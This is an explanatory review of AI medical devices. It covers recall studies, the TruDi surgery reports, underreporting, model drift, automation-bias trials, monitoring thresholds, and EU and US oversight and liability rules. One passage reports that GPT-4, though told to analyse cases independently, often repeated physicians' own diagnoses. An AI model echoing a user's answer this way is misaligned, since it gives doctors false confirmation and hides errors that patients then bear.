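In a recall, a manufacturer removes a faulty product from the market or corrects it, which for software may mean just an update. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. A fault that affected several devices could count as several recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers.

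Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to devices that stopped working or worked too slowly. Ordinary programming errors can cause a wrong diagnosis, so a "diagnostic error" need not mean that a model misjudged a patient's illness. For example, AI devices have been recalled because images could appear flipped or because the software could bring up another patient's scan for comparison. Chen, Teng and colleagues found that design problems in the device or its software accounted for half of AI device recalls (*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*).

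About 43% of the recalls in Lee's study came within a year of authorisation. First recalls were also most frequent in the first year when the researchers accounted for time on the market, which matters because many AI devices are new and have had little time to be recalled later. They estimated that 96.6% of devices would avoid any recall for one year, 93.5% for three and 91.8% for five. By these estimates, about 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

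This pattern fits faults present from the start better than it fits drift, which usually takes time to develop. But it is not evidence that drift is rare, because a manufacturer will recall a device for drift only if someone notices the drift.

### Do devices with clinical evidence have fewer recalls?

Most AI devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are similar to an existing device, which does not require a prospective study in patients. Lee and colleagues found that devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. They suggest that the FDA could require prospective studies, or grant authorisations that expire unless the manufacturer provides more evidence.

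The association looks weaker in a later study. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were recalled about three times as often as devices with one, but the gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% risk of recall within a year if it had no study and 3.7% if it had one. Devices with missing information had an estimated recall rate 39% higher than devices with a study (hazard ratio 1.39), but the uncertainty range of 0.84 to 3.52 means the true rate could also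 be the same or lower. The researchers still count this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

The gap is probably smaller in part because this study, unlike Lee's analysis, separated software sold alone from software built into a machine. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the machines with built-in software but only 2.1% of the software sold alone. Scanners can fail because of parts that image-reading software doesn't have, such as motors and batteries. Recall figures for "AI devices" are therefore a poor guide to the safety of decision support software.

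Devices with reports of usage problems, meaning that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected, were also recalled more often (hazard ratio 3.33, range 0.97 to 10.71). Ren's group suggests that such problems may arise when a device is used in settings unlike those it was designed for, which would include some kinds of distribution shift. However, the analysis counted any report up to August 2024, apparently including those filed after a recall, so some reports may have been a response to the recall rather than an early warning of it.

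### Sinus surgery before and after AI

The best-known reports of harm from an AI device concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning in 2021. In the about three years the device had been on sale before then, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since the change. At least ten people had reportedly been injured. Most of these reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. In one, a surgeon had punctured the base of a patient's skull, and in two others, damage to a major artery had led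 to a stroke.

The FDA has not confirmed these reports and cautions that they can't be used alone to assign blame. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury.

Reports rose from 8 to at least 100, but the FDA advises against using report counts for this kind of comparison over time. Surgeons may have used the system much more after 2021, and a single incident can produce several reports. It is also uncertain which part of the system would have been at fault. Acclarent said the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and plotted the shortest valid path between two points. A wrong instrument position could instead have come from the tracking equipment, which the product needed with or without AI.

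Both patients who had strokes have sued in Texas. One suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the allegations, and both cases were continuing when Reuters published its report. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the system's effect is hard to separate from that of the surgeon's technique. A lawyer for one patient told a judge that the surgeon's records gave no sign that the surgeon knew the artery was close. If so, the surgeon may have trusted a wrong display, but the records are under a court order and Reuters could not examine them.

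The errors alleged in the lawsuits concern the location of an instrument, which a surgeon has to judge within seconds, not the cause of an illness. Even if the lawsuits succeed, they would not show that doctors accept wrong diagnoses from AI.

### What investigators have found

No coroner, court or patient-safety body appears to have published a finding that a clinician harmed a patient by following a wrong AI diagnosis. The nearest official investigation, by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, examined a different kind of software, the online forms that patients use to contact their family doctor. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that the use of these tools had led to harm and death in a small number of cases. In one case, a patient who had previously had skin cancer filled in a second form that did not flag this history. The software did not offer a diagnosis, but staff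 relied on the form and treated the request as routine, and the diagnosis of a new cancer was delayed. The investigators thought that other incidents had probably gone unreported.

Law firms expect questions about clinicians' reliance on AI to reach coroners. Hill Dickinson's *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* (2026) suggests that a coroner may need to know which clinicians relied on an output and what checks they were expected to make. If the model is opaque, the coroner may also need an expert to explain how the output affected the decision. The article advises hospitals to keep usage logs and a history of software versions, because an investigator cannot reconstruct the advice a doctor saw if the software has since changed and nobody kept a copy. It discusses these cases as a future possibility and gives no examples.

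The FDA can investigate problems itself, but current and former employees told Reuters it has fewer people to do so. One unit that assessed AI devices had about 40 staff in early 2025 and lost about 15 of them to layoffs and departures. The health department says the FDA holds AI devices to the same standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

### Why following a wrong output leaves little trace

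Many of the tools discussed in earlier sections would not appear in these studies. The studies covered devices that the FDA had authorised, but many risk scores built into health record software, including Epic's sepsis model, came into use without FDA authorisation. A doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a diagnosis is not using an authorised device either.

Even an error involving an authorised device is hard to trace. Suppose that the woman with a blood pressure of 82/48 has had a heart attack, but an AI tool names sepsis as the likely cause. Her doctor agrees and gives her a large volume of fluid, and she develops severe breathing difficulty. Her record will probably contain the doctor's diagnosis of sepsis, the order for fluid and a later correction. Anyone reviewing it would see a diagnostic error by a doctor, because the doctor made the diagnosis. For the event to reach MAUDE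 as a problem with the AI, several things have to happen:

1. Someone has to discover that the diagnosis was wrong.
2. They have to know that the tool suggested it.
3. They have to think that the suggestion influenced the doctor, who might have made the same mistake alone.
4. They have to regard a wrong suggestion as a device problem, and not just as advice the doctor should have rejected.
5. The hospital has to report it, and if the patient survives, its duty is normally to tell the manufacturer, which then decides whether to tell the FDA.

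If each step happened half the time, only about 3% of such cases would be reported. The real figure is unknown.

Errors of omission are even harder to find. If a sepsis model gives no alert and so a nurse checks the patient later than usual, the record may contain nothing that connects the delay with the software. Even a detailed log may not settle the matter, as the death of the infant in the Nairobi trial showed.

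### Why drift is not a malfunction

A reporting system based on individual patients is poorly suited to detecting drift. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of a disease in a patient who turns out not to have it. Nobody can call that a malfunction, because one in five such patients should not have the disease. But if the device gave the same prediction to 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, it would clearly be miscalibrated.

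The problem is even harder to see when the predicted risks are low. Suppose that a model has drifted and now gives a 5% risk of deterioration to patients whose true risk is 11%. A nurse looks after ten of them. If the model were right, the chance that at least one would deteriorate would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%,$$

and with the true risk it is

$$1 - 0.89^{10} \approx 69\%.$$

One patient's deterioration would therefore not surprise the nurse in either case, or give anyone a reason to file a report. Over 1,000 patients, the hospital would expect 50 to deteriorate and about 110 would, but it would notice only if someone added up the outcomes.

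Reports are better at revealing faults that are obvious from one event. MAUDE contains only two reports about a system that lets staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely, but both describe emergency alerts that never reached the people meant to receive them. Two reports can't show how often this happens.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send the FDA an update every three months if they have substantially changed a device's training data or the conditions in which it is used. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients receive similar results, which could reveal some problems that no individual report would show. But Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the patients a device is used on can change without the manufacturer knowing. The hospital is more likely to know, and the present rules do not require it to report such a change to anyone.

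## Human oversight, workflow design and monitoring as safeguards

Few wrong outputs reach a regulator, so hospitals rely mainly on the clinician who reads an output to notice that it is wrong. AHRQ observes that this arrangement depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, and that they do not always do so. Hospitals can try to improve clinicians' reviews by changing when and how the software gives advice. They also have to check the software themselves, because some faults cannot be seen by looking at one patient at a time.

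### What a clinician needs to catch an error

To catch a wrong output, a clinician needs to compare it with a judgement of the case that did not come from the software. Forming that judgement takes time, and recognising an error takes skill. The clinician also needs the power to override the software. The doctors in the simulated intensive care unit had all of these and stopped most of the unsafe doses, though two junior doctors gave in to the nurse.

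Time may be the hardest of these to provide. Hospitals often buy AI to save work, and AHRQ points out that clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit. In a trial described below, physicians took about 11 minutes to work through a written case with AI. Epic's sepsis model raised 211 alerts per 1,000 visits in the study by Dutta and colleagues. If staff spent 11 minutes on each alert, they would need about 39 hours to find 24 patients with sepsis. Staff can dismiss many alerts much faster, but a nurse who dismisses one in 30 seconds has not assessed the patient independently.

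### A traffic light beside the advice

The researchers in Pakistan who planted errors in ChatGPT's advice have since tested a way to make doctors more careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, as a general guide to how far to trust it. Next to each recommendation, they saw a red, amber or green light and a score for the recommendation's likely accuracy, which was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

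The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point gap between flawed and error-free advice in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The 7.6 points are an average over cases with sound and flawed advice, so the physicians may have rejected more errors, accepted more good advice, or both.

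The traffic light is more than a nudge to be careful. A red light signals that other models have flagged ChatGPT's advice as doubtful, which gives the physician new evidence about the case. Some physicians may have improved by deferring to the light instead of to ChatGPT. That could still help patients, but only when the other models detect the error. They may detect planted errors easily, but they are more likely to share ChatGPT's own mistakes because they were trained on much the same text, and the light could then be green even though the advice is wrong.

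### Software that withholds its advice

Another approach, selective prediction, hides advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* on 259 clinicians in nine US states, using the kind of cases they had used to test heat maps. Each clinician read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

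The clinicians had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, a model rated how likely each of the three conditions was. Three of these six patients came from a set in which at least one rating was potentially harmful. One group saw every rating. For the other group, the software replaced each wrong rating with a message that the model "defers to you". It also hid a few correct ratings, about one in nine of those hidden, to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only the conditions whose ratings the software would hide.

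| | No AI | Ratings shown | Ratings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong ratings eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as if they had seen the wrong ratings. For example, if the software rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, a clinician may treat only the heart failure, even though the same clinician might have considered pneumonia without the software. Everyone in that group had first confirmed that a deferral did not count for or against a diagnosis and that they should make their own assessment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take a missing rating as a sign that the condition is absent, or that conditions with visible ratings may come to mind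 more easily. They add that, in this illness, missing a needed treatment may be more harmful than giving an unneeded one.

When the software deferred, clinicians who had used decision support before missed only 2 percentage points more treatments than they did without AI, compared with 13 points more among the rest. People may learn to handle deferrals with experience. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

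Selective prediction had an advantage in the study that it would not have in a hospital, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which ratings to hide. Real software would have to use something like the model's own uncertainty estimate, and a model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions, especially for patients unlike those in its training data. The software might then keep showing advice when drift had made it unreliable.

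### Should the doctor or the AI answer first?

A doctor who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's has at least formed an independent judgement. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared this order with seeing the AI's answer first, among 70 US physicians. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The cases and scoring were the same as in Goh's trial, where access to ordinary GPT-4 had made little difference.

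In one trial, physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first. Those who answered first had scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, though part of their improvement may have come from considering the case twice. The 3-point gap could be chance, and the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

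That seems to count against asking doctors to answer first when the AI's advice is good, as it was in this trial. The AI averaged 87% alone, and the researchers planted no errors. The trial did not test the main reason to have doctors answer first, which is to limit the damage when the advice is wrong. Even good advice did not always help. When physicians revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

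The order in which the physician and the AI answered also changed what the AI wrote. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. Everett and colleagues examined a random sample of 58 cases. The AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician had answered first, and in 3% of the others.

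This matters because an AI that copies the doctor's answer does not confirm it by agreeing. In the earlier example, the doctor is wrong about 20 patients in 100, the model is wrong about 10, and their errors are unrelated. The model would contradict the doctor on 18 of the doctor's 20 errors. If it copied the doctor half the time, it would contradict only about 9, and the doctor would feel more confident about the other 11. A developer could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

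### Practising without the software

Independent judgement also depends on clinicians keeping their skills, and some hospitals have begun to set rules for this. Staff at the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York must be able to do a task themselves before they use an AI tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees get it. An article in CHEST Physician, a publication for lung and intensive care specialists, says trainees must work out their own summary of the problem, possible diagnoses and plan before they consult AI.

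No published trial appears to have tested whether any of these measures preserves skill. The Brooklyn rule addresses never-skilling more than deskilling, because a doctor who could do a task before getting the software may no longer be able to do it three years later.

Two of the colonoscopy studies come close to testing scheduled practice without AI, although neither set out to. The Polish endoscopists worked without the tool on some days, and the Japanese endoscopists did so in half of their rooms. Unassisted detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. Regular days without AI did not prevent the Polish decline if it was a real loss of skill, and if it was not, there is no evidence that such days were needed. A proper test would randomly assign some clinicians to regular sessions without AI and others to constant use, then compare both groups with the software off.

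Sessions without AI can also harm patients. In the lung pathology trial, accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower without AI, so diagnosing 100 cases without it would lead to eight or nine more errors. A hospital could avoid many of these errors by having pathologists record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. They would get the practice and patients would still benefit from the AI, though making a diagnosis that the AI will check may be less demanding than working without it.

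### Checking a model where it is used

In 2023, 65% of US hospitals used AI or other predictive models, according to a 2025 study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy with their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. A single test before installation could count as an evaluation, so the share that kept checking was probably lower.

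A doctor can ignore a model's score but usually cannot switch the model off for the whole hospital. The University of Michigan's clinical AI oversight committee did switch off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, when it began to raise many false alerts. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Staff could hardly miss so many alerts, but it would have been much harder to notice if the model had started raising too few.

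A committee also has to decide how bad the figures must be before it acts, and it has little guidance. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews of how clinical AI performs and is governed after development. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring, but they had no settled standards for how to measure performance, when a hospital should act or what it should then do. They also offered little evidence from systems in routine use. El Arab and colleagues caution that the reviews may draw on the same sources, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

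### How bad is bad enough?

A threshold has to distinguish a failing model from bad luck. If a model gives each of $n$ patients a risk of $p$, the hospital should expect $np$ of them to deteriorate, with a standard deviation (the usual size of chance variation) of

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)}.$$

If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 5% and the model is sound, about 5 of them should deteriorate, give or take about 2. A hospital that investigates whenever 10 or more deteriorate would investigate a sound model about 3% of the time. It would miss a faulty model, whose "5%" patients really had an 11% risk, about a third of the time. If it checked 20 sound models this way every month, it would investigate about seven false alarms a year. With 1,000 patients per check and a threshold of 65, it would almost never miss the faulty model, but a small hospital might need years to collect that many outcomes.

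Al-Horani and Tadesse propose reviewing a model if its AUROC falls by more than 5% or its calibration slope is off by more than 20%. They would investigate if the population stability index rose above 0.1 and retrain the model if it rose above 0.2. After looking for the cause, the hospital would keep monitoring the model, recalibrate it or return to an earlier version.

They did not test these thresholds, but results from earlier sections suggest how the thresholds would work. None of Kopanitsa's four systems would have crossed the AUROC or calibration threshold in its first six months. Systems A and B would have crossed the calibration threshold later, and System D the AUROC threshold. System C would never have crossed either, although its slope fell to 0.85.

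The stability index would have had the opposite problem. At the first Perth hospital, the rule would have required almost continuous retraining, even though retraining every three months worked no better there than retraining every six. Al-Horani and Tadesse accept that each hospital must adjust the thresholds to its own patients, and suggest combining the measures into one score to reduce false alarms.

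### Europe's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, explains that medical AI falls into this category if device law requires an outside body to assess it. In practice, that includes most AI used to diagnose or treat individual patients.

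Under the EU AI Act's rule on oversight, a system's maker must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026). The maker must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term that appears in the Act.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act places too much responsibility on makers, because the bias also depends on the conditions of use. They question whether the law should require awareness of the bias or regulate the risk itself. The experiments partly support their doubts. In Qazi's trial, doctors trained in AI still did much worse when the advice contained errors.

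The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists hospitals' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. They must monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities. They must also keep its logs for at least six months. The logs would help an investigator reconstruct what a doctor saw, though many patients complain or sue later than that.

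These duties cover skill and the power to override. They do not explicitly cover time, although "support" could include it, and they do not require clinicians to form a judgement before seeing the output. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately when an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, but it has no equivalent requirement for a diagnosis. Separate verification of every output would be expensive, but a hospital could use it for a sample of cases or for the most dangerous decisions.

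Under the Act, overseers should also notice "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A doctor can notice an extreme dose, but only a team with data on many patients can spot a risk score that is slightly too low for everyone. The Act lets hospitals decide how to organise this work, so they can have clinicians check individual outputs and a separate team check statistics across patients.

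As of December 2026, none of these oversight duties yet applies to AI in medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that date for AI built into medical devices. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applied to all employers using AI. They must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

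Even in 2028, the high-risk rules will cover a product already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. Products intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old model outside these rules as long as nobody significantly redesigned it, though device law would still apply. Exempting unchanged products fits poorly with the evidence on drift, since Kopanitsa's systems got worse while nobody changed them.

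### What US rules require

Decision support software can avoid US device regulation only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the test results. Software for urgent decisions does not normally qualify, because clinicians would not have time for an independent review.

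The FDA's condition concerns what clinicians are able to do, but in the experiments on explanations they often did less than they could. Intensive care doctors, for example, spent about as long on each patient whether or not they saw the AI's reasons. A manufacturer can meet the condition even if hardly anyone reads the information it provides. The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions fits the evidence better, since the pathologists relied on the model more when they had only ten seconds.

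In the same guidance, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. There is only weak evidence that a single answer discourages independent thought more than a list does, since the radiologists in Spitzer's study did worse with a ranked list than with a single diagnosis.

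From January 2025, another federal rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified record software to make 31 kinds of information available to hospitals about each predictive model they supplied. These included the model's intended use, the patients in its training data and its results in outside tests. In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping the requirement to reduce the burden on developers.

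Such information is more useful to a committee choosing a model than to a nurse reading a score, and it cannot replace local testing. The accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely even within one hospital network, so no single set of published results could have shown what to expect at each hospital.

### Who is liable when oversight fails?

When a doctor follows wrong advice from AI software and harms a patient, the doctor is the obvious person to sue, because the software only advised. Under US malpractice law, liability generally depends on whether the doctor gave the care a reasonable doctor would have given. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded in *JAMA* in 2019 that doctors are safest from liability when they give standard care, whatever the AI recommends. A doctor who follows unusual advice that turns out to be wrong risks being held liable. This gives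 doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, even when its unusual advice is better.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the law could also discourage doctors from overruling AI. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Participants saw doctors as more reasonable if they accepted advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give nonstandard care offered no similar protection. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues found that people were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. A radiologist who knows this may hesitate to dismiss an AI finding that is probably false. Real juries hear far more evidence than these participants did, so the effect in court may differ.

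Drift makes it harder to justify blaming the doctor. A doctor cannot be expected to know that a predicted risk of 5% now corresponds to an actual risk of 11%. The hospital has the outcome data that would reveal the change, and the manufacturer can correct the model. Gitau (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that the AI Act does not settle how to divide responsibility between clinician, developer and institution. A separate European proposal on AI liability would have made it easier for injured people to prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

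Patients in the EU will soon have a stronger claim against manufacturers. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the patient shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep a product safe, which might cover some cases of drift.

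The directive does not cover a hospital's failure to monitor a model, which each country's negligence law still governs. That failure could also weaken a patient's claim against the manufacturer, because if the hospital never compared the model's predictions with what happened to its patients, the patient may have little evidence that the model had gone wrong.
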